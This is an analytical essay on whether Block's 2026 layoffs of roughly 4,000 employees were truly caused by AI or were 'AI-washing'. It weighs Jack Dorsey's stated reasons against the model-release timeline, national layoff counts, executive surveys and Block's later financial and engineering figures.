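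Suppose a company has ten fraud analysts and software that can do the work of three. If the manager dismisses three analysts, AI has replaced them. If she dismisses seven because she expects the software to do the work of seven within a year, four of those cuts are anticipatory. She can honestly give AI as her reason, but she is taking a considerable risk, because until the software improves, the three remaining analysts must do the work of seven people or leave some of it undone.

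### A company built around AI

In an interview with Wired, Dorsey called the layoffs "proactive" and described how he wanted to rebuild the company around a layer of AI. He explained this layer more fully in an essay with Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia and a member of Block's board. They published the essay on 31 March, according to Munis's article *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (2026).

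Dorsey and Botha write in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* that one person can effectively lead between three and eight others, so a large organisation needs layers of managers to pass information up and down, and each extra layer slows the flow. They think AI can now do the job of passing on information. Block's staff work remotely, so nearly everything they do leaves a record, such as code, designs and written discussions. Software could use these records to maintain an up-to-date picture of what every team is doing, which Dorsey and Botha call a "world model" of the company.

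They also want a model of Block's customers, built from the payments that pass through Square and Cash App. An "intelligence layer" would use the model to put together financial products for particular customers. It might detect that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage and offer a short loan with suitable repayments before the owner asks, without a product manager having designed the loan.

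Employees would have one of three roles: building or operating something, taking responsibility for a particular problem (such as merchants leaving Square), or coaching colleagues while still doing hands-on work. Block would have no permanent middle managers. Dorsey and Botha discussed the plan in April on a podcast, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*. Dorsey said at most five people stood between him and any employee, and he wanted to reduce this to two or three during 2026. Ideally, he said, all 6,000 employees would report to him.

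Most of this did not exist when Block made the cuts. Dorsey and Botha write that Block is "in the early stages" and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work. On the podcast, Dorsey said that getting the models to make predictions was "very much a research bet". Block did not release Buzz, a workspace that employees share with AI agents, until 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026).

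The essay is therefore better evidence that Block cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work than that AI was already doing it. But Dorsey published it after critics had accused him of AI-washing, when he had good reason to present the layoffs as part of a grander plan.

Even if the plan works completely, it explains only part of the cut. Everyone except the chief executive has one boss, so the number of managers is roughly the headcount divided by the average number of people each manager leads. For Block's 10,205 employees at the end of 2025, that gives:

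- about 1,280 managers if each leads eight people
- about 2,040 if each leads five
- about 3,400 if each leads three

Block cut about 4,200 jobs, more than it could have cut by removing managers alone, even with the smallest teams Dorsey and Botha consider. They would also keep some managers as coaches. Fewer layers might save other employees time in meetings, but the essay contains no estimate of how much. The rest of the cut must depend on AI helping engineers, analysts and others each get more done. Dorsey played this down on the podcast, saying "I don't think this is a productivity thing."

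### Three weeks from idea to decision

After the December holidays, Dorsey asked his team whether they would build Block the same way with the new AI tools, and everyone said no.

That answer is weaker evidence about AI than Dorsey suggests. On the podcast he called Block's old division between Square and Cash App "a mess", so his team might have said no even without any new tools. He would have learned more by also asking how large a company they would build if AI did not exist.

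Dorsey planned the layoffs with a small group in under three weeks and wrote the board a detailed note explaining his reasoning. The board met several times in quick succession, and Botha said that parts of the plan changed in response to comments from managers and directors. He praised Dorsey for not spending six or twelve months on the decision. The note would be the best evidence of what Dorsey expected AI to do, and by when, but Block has not published it.

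Dorsey wanted to spare Block repeated rounds of layoffs and to act before the company was forced to. Block's business was growing, but its shareholders might have said it already had to act. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026) reports that the shares were 76% below their level of five years earlier and that the decline put Dorsey under pressure to make changes.

Nobody on the podcast had much reason to test Dorsey's account, because Sequoia produced the show and Botha had supported the layoffs as a director. Still, Dorsey said he had wondered whether Block would soon be "completely irrelevant". That is a surprising thing for a chief executive to tell shareholders, so it counts slightly in favour of his sincerity.

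### Which tools changed in December?

Dorsey named Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 as the tools that changed in December. Burleigh also writes that Block's leaders noticed how powerful both models were over the holidays, although Dorsey mentioned no version numbers on the podcast. Neither model was on sale until February. The dates below come from Anthropic's release notes, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), and Dorsey's account.

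| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Late December 2025 | Block's leaders try AI tools at home |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| After 5 February 2026 | The "under three weeks" of planning begin |
| 26 February 2026 | Block announces the layoffs |

Dorsey most likely tried earlier versions of the tools and called them by the names of the newest ones. He can be careless with dates in conversation. On the podcast, he first said AI coding agents arrived in January 2024, then corrected himself to 2025. He may also have merged two experiences, since the planning began around the time both February models came out. It is also possible that he had early access, because both companies let some outsiders or staff test the models before release, but he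 did not mention it.

His description of what changed does fit a tool that was available in December. He said the models had gone from building prototypes to understanding large, old code bases like Block's. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2-Codex as better at working in large collections of code and at restructuring them. And on 5 February OpenAI wrote that many of its researchers and engineers found their jobs fundamentally different from two months before, which also points to December. (OpenAI was promoting a product, so its staff's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how much other companies gained.)

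The wrong version numbers also matter little, because the models were similarly capable. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives that model 156 points on an index of general AI ability. Opus 4.5 scored 152, and a model that OpenAI released on 11 December scored 157. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, OpenAI reported 56.4% for its December coding model and 56.8% for its February one. The February model improved far more at operating a computer, but Dorsey was talking about code.

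A less charitable explanation is that Dorsey decided on the cuts for other reasons and later cited the best-known AI models as the reason. The mismatch in dates fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it, because an honest speaker could easily make the same mistake.

The timing is a more serious problem for Dorsey than the names. By his own account, the AI improvement he relied on was about two months old when he cut two-fifths of the staff, and it was in coding, not support or compliance.

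### Was the bet reasonable?

Anton Korinek, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that AI had advanced rapidly in the previous few months and that white-collar jobs might now come under more serious threat. Once a few companies began cutting jobs, he said, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit".

Competition can make it rational to cut jobs early, even when the tools are unfinished. If a rival payments company halves its costs and lowers its fees, Square has to match those fees or lose shops. But this pressure applies mainly to companies that follow, and Block went first, so Dorsey was responding to cuts he expected competitors to make. Debbie O'Brien, who lost her job on the Goose team, similarly described the decision to Estrada as a "light switch" choice about risk and survival.

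Omar Garriott, who directs an institute for entrepreneurship and technology at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, accepted Dorsey's explanation entirely. In *Is AI the Strategy—or the Scapegoat—Behind Block’s 40% Layoff?*, Mitchell quotes him as saying that the cut was about AI "and nothing more". Garriott rejects the idea that technology companies are bloated, pointing out that the sector produces 15% of American GDP with 7% of employment. He also says that none of the five large technology companies where he worked felt overstaffed.

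His figures cover the whole industry, and Block could be overstaffed even if the industry is lean. Dorsey admits that Block was once overstaffed. Garriott conceded that companies had not yet got AI working smoothly across their whole organisations, so even his defence of Dorsey depends partly on future progress.

Josh Bersin, an analyst of human resources and workplace technology, was more doubtful. He thought AI might be "a great excuse to clean up the org chart". His firm had studied more than 70 companies and found that most of those using AI to raise individual productivity did not eliminate many jobs. He argued that saving labour on the scale Block intended requires a company to redesign how it works.

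Dorsey agrees with Bersin about this, but they disagree about whether the redesign or the job cuts should come first. Bersin would expect a company to redesign its work and then find out how many people it needs. Block cut the jobs while much of its redesign was still only planned. Bersin asked why, if AI was going to transform the business, it was not doing so already. Block could reply that it had been automating work for over a year, but the essay supports Bersin's point that the main rebuilding was still ahead.

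Bersin also warned that companies have to pay for the AI that replaces workers. He estimated that replacing an outsourced support agent who costs $35,000 a year would still mean spending $15,000 to $20,000 on AI. The company would save about half of the agent's cost, so job cuts made in anticipation of AI can save less than managers expected, even if the software works as well as they hoped.

Yousef Khalili called a 40% reduction "front-running the curve" in Observer's *Block, A.I. and the Front-Running of the Curve* (2026). He accepted that AI was already automating some code, compliance documents and customer queries, but thought it could not yet reliably replace the judgement and institutional knowledge that a large payments company needs. He also thought investors were rewarding "expected efficiency rather than demonstrated efficiency".

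Khalili is an executive at Quant, which sells "digital employee" technology, so he had little commercial reason to play down what AI could do. He also argues that companies need better systems for coordinating agents, a claim he did have a commercial reason to make. He accuses Dorsey of recklessness, not lying, and praises him for naming AI openly instead of using restructuring as cover. Recklessness is easier to support than AI-washing because it requires no knowledge of Dorsey's motives.

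### Is a sincere bet AI-washing?

A sincere bet on AI is not AI-washing if AI is the main reason for the cut, even if the bet is foolish. Forrester's broader definition could still cover Block's layoffs if Dorsey wanted higher profits and believed AI would make them possible. But that definition would also cover most sincere decisions to automate, since companies usually automate to save money.

But in a passage of the memo that Munis quotes, Dorsey also wrote that "we're already seeing" a new way of working. This was true in a modest sense, since Block's engineers were shipping over 40% more code than in September.

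Dorsey's letter to shareholders is harder to defend. He wrote that a significantly smaller team using Block's tools "can do more and do it better". An investor could reasonably conclude that Block had tried this across the company, but it had published figures only for engineering. If Dorsey knew he was describing a hope, he exaggerated how ready the tools were. That would be AI-washing in the older sense of overstating what a company's AI can do, but he could still have been honest about why he cut the jobs.

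A chief executive who needs higher profits will find it easy to believe that AI is about to make thousands of jobs unnecessary, and may ask for less proof than he would for an unwelcome forecast. But even if Dorsey sincerely believed the forecast, it was the real reason for the cut only if he would not have made the cut without it.

Dorsey and Botha write that if a company has no deep understanding of something difficult, AI is "just a cost optimization story". They say such a company cuts staff and has better margins for a few quarters, but a stronger competitor eventually absorbs it. They believe Block will avoid this because of what it knows about its customers' finances. By their standard, the layoffs alone prove nothing about Block's AI strategy, because companies with and without that kind of understanding both start by cutting staff.

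### Was Dorsey right about AI?

AI agents improved quickly after the layoffs. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI's index shows the same trend. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it ranked second among 155 models. It has since fallen to 37th of 240, and the best model now scores 173, 17 points more than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had scored only four points more than Opus 4.5.

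Dorsey was therefore right to expect rapid progress, and critics who thought AI would stay roughly as capable as it was in February were wrong. But that doesn't show he had good enough grounds to dismiss 4,000 people because of his forecast. Four months before the layoffs, the best agent was failing at more than 97% of the freelance projects. The coding tools had improved since then, but Dorsey could not know how soon agents would catch up in other kinds of work.

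Block expected to complete most of the restructuring by the end of June, months before Fable 5.2 came out, so in the meantime it had neither the dismissed employees nor the AI agents available in November. But keeping the 4,000 jobs until early November would have cost roughly another $1 billion, by Om Malik's payroll estimate. Cutting early saved Block that money whether Dorsey was betting on AI or merely wanted lower costs.

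Relying on the next model also makes a company dependent on the model's supplier. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to it three days later. Block could have used other models, but a company that had cut staff expecting to use Fable 5 would have had to use weaker tools or finish fewer tasks.

The 41.3% score is for freelance projects, which have a clear brief and an end. Many of Block's employees had continuing duties, such as keeping payments running, watching for fraud and answering to regulators, so the score does not mean that AI can do 41% of the jobs at a payments company. Its closeness to the share of staff Block cut is a coincidence. The best agent also fell short of the human professional on more than half of the projects.

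In *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, Adams (2026) reports that by August Dorsey was saying Block developed and shipped products faster despite the cuts, and that other businesses could copy its approach. If he is right, that supports his prediction about AI, but it doesn't show why he made the cuts. An executive who had used AI as a pretext in February would have looked just as far-sighted by November. Dorsey's note to the board could help show his reasons if it names the tasks he expected AI to take over and gives dates for them.

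## What do wider data on AI and layoffs say about the accusation?

Some of Block's critics reasoned that if AI was eliminating few jobs in the United States as a whole, it probably hadn't eliminated 4,000 at a single payments firm. Small relied on an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs. Gizmodo used a survey of executives and layoff counts, and Angelo used the same survey and a report by the research firm Oxford Economics. All of these figures are for the period before Block's announcement, and most are for 2025.

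### How many job cuts do companies attribute to AI?

The usual source is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the employers' stated reasons. CME Group (2026) explains that the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and advises caution partly because the count doesn't separate cuts due soon from cuts planned for later.

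Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the 1.2 million total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026). They attributed more than four times as many to market and economic conditions.

Gizmodo put AI's share of job losses that year at less than 1%. That is compatible with AI's share of announced layoffs, because most people who lose their jobs never appear in a corporate announcement. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI’s Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*, 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans lose a job in a typical month. AI accounted for about 0.3% of a year of those losses.

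On 7 January, seven weeks before Block's cuts, Oxford Economics published *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* (2026), which concluded that companies "don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale". Part of its evidence was Challenger's count, so a critic who cites both is partly citing the same numbers twice. Oxford thought even the 4.5% was more likely too high than too low, because investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or managers' mistakes.

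NewsNation quotes Ben May, who directs Oxford's global economic research, as saying that he and his colleagues suspected some firms of "trying to dress up layoffs as a good news story". Angelo's article on Block presented this suspicion about some firms as a finding that many supposed AI layoffs "were actually the result of past overhiring".

Employers have cited AI far more often since then. The March figure in the table comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, the May figure from CME Group, and the October figure from Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The totals for November and for the year come from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's latest release.

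| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The monthly figures fell sharply between May and October and rose again in November, which changes in AI's usefulness can't explain. A few large announcements probably cause most of the movement. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). A plan like that can add thousands of jobs to one month's count, even though some of those people will keep working for years.

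### Why the counts cannot detect AI-washing

Challenger sorts layoffs by the reason employers give, so it counts a false explanation the same way as a true one. Suppose three companies each cut 1,000 jobs. The first replaced people with AI and says so. The second overhired and blames AI. The third also replaced people with AI, but fears bad publicity and calls the cut a restructuring. The count would show 2,000 jobs lost to AI, which is the correct total only because the two false explanations cancel out.

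Block gave AI as the reason for its layoffs in its shareholder letter but restructuring in its legal filing, so its category in the layoff data depends on which explanation Challenger used. Employers attributed 4,680 cuts to AI in February, the month Block announced more than 4,000. Challenger's report doesn't name the companies in each category, but CFi.CN lists Block among those that cited AI this year. If Challenger followed the letter and counted about 4,000 jobs, Block accounts for roughly 85% of that month's AI total. If it had followed the filing, the same jobs would have appeared under restructuring, leaving fewer than 700 for AI. The February count therefore can't serve as independent evidence about Block, because most of it probably rests on Dorsey's own explanation.

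Even honest employers can mean different things when they give AI as the reason for layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that AI was replacing the money for certain roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can truthfully name AI as the reason, even if no software has taken over their work.

The most direct evidence that AI-washing is common comes from managers themselves. In TechRadar's *The AI layoff narrative is missing the real story*, the investor Murad Salikhov cites research in which nearly 60% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI's role in layoffs because stakeholders respond better to that explanation. This makes it reasonable to be suspicious of any company's AI explanation, including Block's. But some of these managers may have been emphasising a real reason, and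 the survey doesn't show how often AI was the main cause.

Lichtenberg points out that the counts also leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people resign. These may matter more than layoffs. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the effects on workers have so far appeared in stagnant hiring, not in more layoffs.

Hiring can slow for many reasons, but if AI reduces employment mainly by leading companies to hire less, a low count of AI layoffs is a poor measure of how much work AI can do. Block would also be unusual in that case, since Dorsey dismissed people when he could have let the workforce shrink through resignations.

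A better count of layoffs caused by AI would need more information from employers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want layoff plans to name the work that AI changes. Outsiders could then check whether a company later hired people to do that work. Block's announcement named no such work.

### Comparing 4,000 layoffs with a national estimate

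Small wrote that AI was eliminating only 5,000 to 10,000 jobs a month "across all U.S. sectors", which was "hardly enough to justify Block's massive cuts". This misdescribes Goldman Sachs's estimate, which The Star reported as the amount that sectors affected by AI, such as technology, were taking off monthly U.S. job growth. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei called the losses "visible but moderate" (Sozzi, 2026, *Goldman Sachs warns AI-fueled layoffs could raise the unemployment rate this year*). Mei had found that job growth had slowed, and in a few cases turned negative, in the industries where companies could most readily use AI.

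Block's 4,000 cuts equal between 3% and 7% of Goldman's estimate of the national effect over a year, which comes to 60,000 to 120,000 jobs. They equal 40% to 80% of the estimate for a single month, which looks bad for Dorsey because it seems unlikely that one company with 10,000 employees could account for so much of a national effect. But Goldman's estimate repeats every month, while Block made a cut of this size once, so the monthly comparison overstates Block's share.

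The two numbers also measure different things. Block's 4,000 is a gross figure, the number of jobs one company eliminated. Goldman's is a net figure, which also reflects the jobs that other companies in those sectors created. If 1,000 of Block's former engineers find work at other software companies that are expanding, Block has still cut 4,000 jobs, but the sector has lost only 3,000. (Some of Block's cuts were outside the United States, so they don't belong in an American total at all.)

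In a later Goldman Sachs analysis, *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026), the economist Elsie Peng separated occupations in which AI tends to replace workers from those in which it tends to help them. She combined a score for how easily AI could displace each occupation with an index, developed at the International Monetary Fund, of how well AI complements human workers. She found that over the previous year AI had reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month overall, but had added about 9,000 a month in the occupations where it helped workers. That implies a loss of about 25,000 a month in the occupations where it replaced them, over 50% more than the net figure. The 25,000 is a change in employment across whole occupations, not a count of dismissals.

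Goldman's estimates have stayed fairly low since. Lichtenberg gives its June figure as about 11,000 jobs a month, and in July the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs put the effect at 10,000 to 15,000, according to the Miami Herald. These are somewhat higher than the estimate Small used, but the bank changed its methods over that period, so the figures don't form a reliable trend. Peng thought her figure probably overstated the loss, because it did not fully include hiring to build data centres or the extra demand that AI creates by raising incomes.

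Goldman's December 2026 analysis also gives a gross figure of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This figure is more comparable to Block's 4,000, but it has the same weakness as Challenger's count because Goldman included a layoff only if the company had named AI.

### Can a small average hide large cuts?

The survey that Gizmodo and Angelo cited is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives at companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their company over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

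In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 60% of respondents expected AI to have no effect on employment over the next three years, about 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and only around 5% expected a larger one. Block cut 41% of its workforce in a day. Based on these figures alone, its explanation would deserve a lot of doubt.

However, a small average effect is consistent with very large effects at a few companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that software companies employ 2% of a country's workers, and that AI lets them manage with 30% fewer people but changes nothing elsewhere. Total employment then falls by 0.6% (2% of 30%), slightly less than the executives predicted. More than nine in ten executives could truthfully report no effect, and a software company could truthfully attribute a 30% staff cut to AI.

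Block resembles the software companies in this example more than it resembles the average employer. Engineers probably made up most of its workforce, and it had built its own AI agent. Yotzov and colleagues report that the executives in the survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so many probably had little or no experience with the coding tools that Dorsey said had changed his mind in December.

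Anticipatory cuts look much more common in a survey from the Harvard Business Review. Sozzi reports that 39% of companies in it had made low to moderate staff reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. This may be compatible with the finding that nine in ten saw no effect, because the two surveys used different samples and asked different questions. An executive who dismissed people because of what AI might do next year could honestly answer that AI had not yet affected employment. If so, Dorsey's bet was less unusual than the working paper suggests, though few companies can have bet as much.

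Data on the technology industry are more relevant to Block than national averages, but they are hard to interpret. Briggs said in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that AI's effect was visible in technology, whose share of American employment had dropped below its long-term trend. That drop could also come from companies correcting their pandemic hiring, which is what critics say happened at Block. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found that layoffs in the information sector, which covers media and technology, had been rising since December 2025. It could not link the rise directly to AI, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026). The timing matches Dorsey's account of when the tools improved, but this is weak evidence because many technology companies had also overhired.

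The wider data justify asking Block for more proof than it gave, but they can't replace evidence from inside the company, such as its figures for engineers' output.

### Did other companies reach the same conclusion?

National figures are a much better test of Dorsey's forecast that most companies would make similar changes within a year. With less than three months left, the forecast looks very unlikely to come true. Only 25% of American workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites, so most cannot yet have reorganised around it. Lichtenberg also reports that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, just 1% of everyone on their payrolls. Goldman's economists wrote that the year had begun with fears of an AI-driven wave of layoffs, but the layoff rate had "remained historically low". They expect AI to displace more workers after 2027.

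Announced cuts also fell, by 41% in the first eleven months of 2026, although more than half of the decline came from government jobs. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in the same period of 2025, and cuts at financial technology companies more than tripled to 15,034. Salikhov cites PayPal, which is eliminating about 20% of its workforce, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which cut 14%. Some companies in Block's industry have thus moved in the direction Dorsey predicted, but with much smaller cuts. They may have seen the same potential in AI, or they may have had surplus staff too and noticed how investors reacted to Block's announcement.

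Most companies that cited AI for job cuts did not get a jump in their share price like Block's. The Irish Times describes a Financial Times analysis of AI-related job cuts announced over the previous year, which found that fewer than half of the announcements lifted the company's shares the following day. Over the next 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies. Like CNBC's count of 23 companies, this suggests that citing AI did not reliably please shareholders.

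## What happened at Block after the cuts?

By early November 2026, Block had published results for three quarters of the year, two of which fell entirely after the layoffs. These results are useful for judging the accusation only where the competing explanations imply different outcomes.

| If this was true in February | Output should | Outsiders should also see |
|---|---|---|
| Block had thousands of surplus staff | hold up | little change in how the work gets done |
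| AI could do the dismissed employees' work | hold up | AI doing tasks that people used to do |
| Block needed the staff and AI could not replace them | fall, or grow more slowly | rehiring and service failures |

Good financial results make it less likely that Block dismissed people it needed, but they can't show whether the dismissed employees had too little to do or AI took over their work, because both would produce nearly the same results. If Block made the cuts because it expected AI to do the work later, there would probably be some months of strain, and then AI would take over more of the work as it improved.

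### Did the business suffer?

Block's business kept growing quickly. The first-half 2026 figures below come from Block's first-quarter letter and its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The third-quarter figures come from 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Block's third-quarter letter.

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth over a year | Adjusted operating income | Growth over a year |
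|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $588 million | 46% |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% | $728 million | 56% |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $864 million | 57% |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $923 million | 92% |

Measured over two years, Block's gross profit growth did not weaken during 2026. It was 38% in the first quarter (1.09 × 1.27 = 1.38), 43% in the second and 44% in the third. Year-over-year growth slowed from 27% to 22%, which could be an early sign of missing staff, but growth had sped up during 2025, so the comparison with the previous year became harder.

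Block also raised its full-year forecast three times. In February it expected gross profit of $12.2 billion. By November it expected $12.63 billion, Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported for Reuters in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*.

This is fairly strong evidence that Block could do without most of the people it dismissed, at least for seven months. It isn't stronger because payments companies keep earning from products that former employees built. New customers are a better test because current staff have to win them. Square's American payment volume grew 10% in the second quarter, its fastest rate in three years, and Block credited both new and existing sellers. But advertising and salespeople may explain much of that growth, since Block spent 21% more on sales and marketing than a year earlier and had expanded its field sales team in the first quarter.

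Lending explains even more of the overall growth. The category that includes loans and banking accounted for about 70% of gross profit growth in the first quarter and just over 60% in the second. In the third quarter, Block's new consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Since lending needs few extra employees, this growth doesn't help show whether overhiring or AI explains the layoffs.

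Gross profit also leaves out bad loans. Block's losses on loans, payments and other customer debts rose 65.6% to $601.7 million in the third quarter, from about $363 million a year earlier. Deducting them from gross profit in both years gives:

(3,240 − 602) ÷ (2,662 − 363) = 2,638 ÷ 2,299 = 1.15

After these losses, growth was therefore about 15% rather than 22%, but that is still healthy for a company that has just laid off two-fifths of its staff.

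Loan losses are also one of the first figures that the staff cuts might affect, since a lender that checks borrowers badly will lose money. The losses grew faster than lending did, which is a mild warning. Ahuja told Shaju and Srivastava that repayment rates were strong, and in August Block attributed the rising losses mainly to the volume of loans. It was also moving customers towards a six-week loan, so losses from any bad lending decisions made after the layoffs should have begun to appear by the autumn. The figures don't show a breakdown in credit checks, but they are consistent with a modest decline in quality.

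### Legal bills that the layoffs did not cause

Block's unadjusted results look much worse than its adjusted ones. It had an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, after deducting $852 million in restructuring and legal charges. In the third quarter it recorded another $435 million of charges, most of them legal.

Two cases account for much of the legal cost. Block set aside $764 million for a proposed agreement with the US Justice Department, according to Basis Desk's *Block Reserves $764M for Planned DOJ Bank Secrecy Act Deal* (2026). The agreement would defer a charge under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial companies to help detect money laundering. On 17 November, Block also agreed in principle to pay about $442.5 million to shareholders who had sued it, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action*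 (2026). The settlement, which still needs court approval, covers shareholders who bought shares between February 2020 and August 2024, well before the layoffs.

Neither case is evidence that the cuts failed, so adjusted operating income is the fairer measure here. But it also leaves out severance, which was a cost of the layoffs.

### What the cuts cost and saved

Block recorded $495 million in restructuring charges through September, near the top of the range it gave in February. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that figure and projected savings of $800 million to $900 million a year. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gave the same $495 million in August, so the charges had stopped growing by then. At the projected rate, the savings would cover the charges in about seven months.

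The saving comes to roughly $200,000 for each of the 4,200 or so jobs cut, well below Om Malik's estimate of $340,000 in pay per employee. Block may have dismissed staff who earned less than average, or spent part of the saving on AI and on pay rises for those who stayed. Or its projection may leave out share awards, which averaged $118,000 per employee in 2025. By Block's own figures, waiting until November for better AI would have cost it about $600 million, compared with the $1 billion that Malik's estimate implies.

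The same projection helps to explain the 92% rise in adjusted operating income. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the rise "almost entirely" to Cash App's lending, but the layoffs probably contributed about half of it. Adjusted operating income was $443 million higher than in the third quarter of 2025, and the increase divides roughly as follows:

- $200 million to $225 million came from the layoffs, a quarter of the projected annual saving.
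- Close to $68 million came from not repeating the staff event in Oakland, assuming Block held nothing similar in 2026.
- The remaining $150 million to $175 million came from growth, after higher loan losses, marketing and other costs.

Without the event, the year-earlier figure would have been about $548 million and the rise 68%.

In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) linked Block's wider profit margin to the layoffs. The link is sound, but it does not particularly support Dorsey's explanation, because dismissing idle employees would have saved as much. The savings mainly show that Block did not have to replace the laid-off employees with equally expensive contractors or software.

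Spending on product development, which covers most of Block's engineers, fell by much less than headcount. It was down 16% from a year earlier in the second quarter and 11% in the third, to $636 million. Another Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), interprets the third-quarter fall, alongside rising gross profit, as a sign that AI is making up for the lost staff. But both figures would be explained just as well if Block had more staff than it needed before the cuts.

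The 11% drop is small. It comes to about $79 million a quarter, a little over a third of the projected savings, although engineers probably made up more than half of the workforce. One possible reason is the cost of AI tools. In the first quarter, Block said higher software and cloud costs had offset part of its savings on product development staff. Retention pay, like the 75% raise it offered Naoko Takeda, would also offset savings.

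Block may also have cut more heavily outside engineering, where it had published little evidence that AI could do the work. The accounts don't distinguish between these possibilities, so they are only weak evidence against Dorsey.

### Is AI doing more of the work?

The best evidence for Dorsey's position comes from the work of the engineers who stayed. Block reported that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to production code as in January. AI tools reviewed more than 90% of proposed changes in the first half of April. According to Block's next letter, AI agents helped write and review nearly all proposed changes in June.

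Having fewer engineers can raise the number of changes per engineer, but it would not explain the whole increase if Block dismissed 41% of its engineers, the same share as in the whole company. The remaining 59%, averaging 2.5 times as many changes each, would make 0.59 × 2.5 = 1.48 times as many as the full team did in January. If Block dismissed a smaller share of its engineers, the total rose even more.

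Laying off people who had too little to do would not raise the total by half. The rise is therefore moderate evidence that AI was doing real work at Block, and it is the clearest fact in the record that overhiring alone can't explain. Smaller teams with fewer meetings might also have helped, but they are very unlikely to have added that much in three months.

The comparison has weaknesses. Block counted changes without measuring what they achieved, and engineers working with AI may split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count. The figure and Ahuja's earlier 40% don't show a trend, because the 40% measured code shipped rather than changes. Zamost's point that the layoffs forced people to rely on AI applies here too. Figures from April also can't show what the tools could do when Dorsey planned the cuts. They fit cuts made in anticipation of what AI would do at least as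 well as cuts based on work it had already taken over.

Dorsey's August claim of faster product releases, which Adams reported, is harder to check. Block did release a good deal around that time, including:

- Cash App Tags, small chips that customers tap to pay
- a mobile phone plan at $40 a month
- stablecoins in Cash App, which are digital currencies tied to the dollar
- a feature that lets customers choose instalments before they make a purchase

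Block published no count of releases for earlier quarters, though, so the list doesn't show whether the company sped up. Some of these products, particularly the hardware, were probably well under way before February. The engineering figures make the claim believable, but it adds little to them.

Dorsey also has a new reason to make such claims. Block now uses a business platform called Builderlab to sell the AI tools it built for its own staff. Owen Jennings, the chief operating officer, told Shaju and Srivastava that he expected Block's first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. When Block credits its AI tools for helping it run better with 4,000 fewer people, it is also advertising them. Sales to other companies would be some evidence that the tools are useful, but not that the tools replaced the people Block dismissed.

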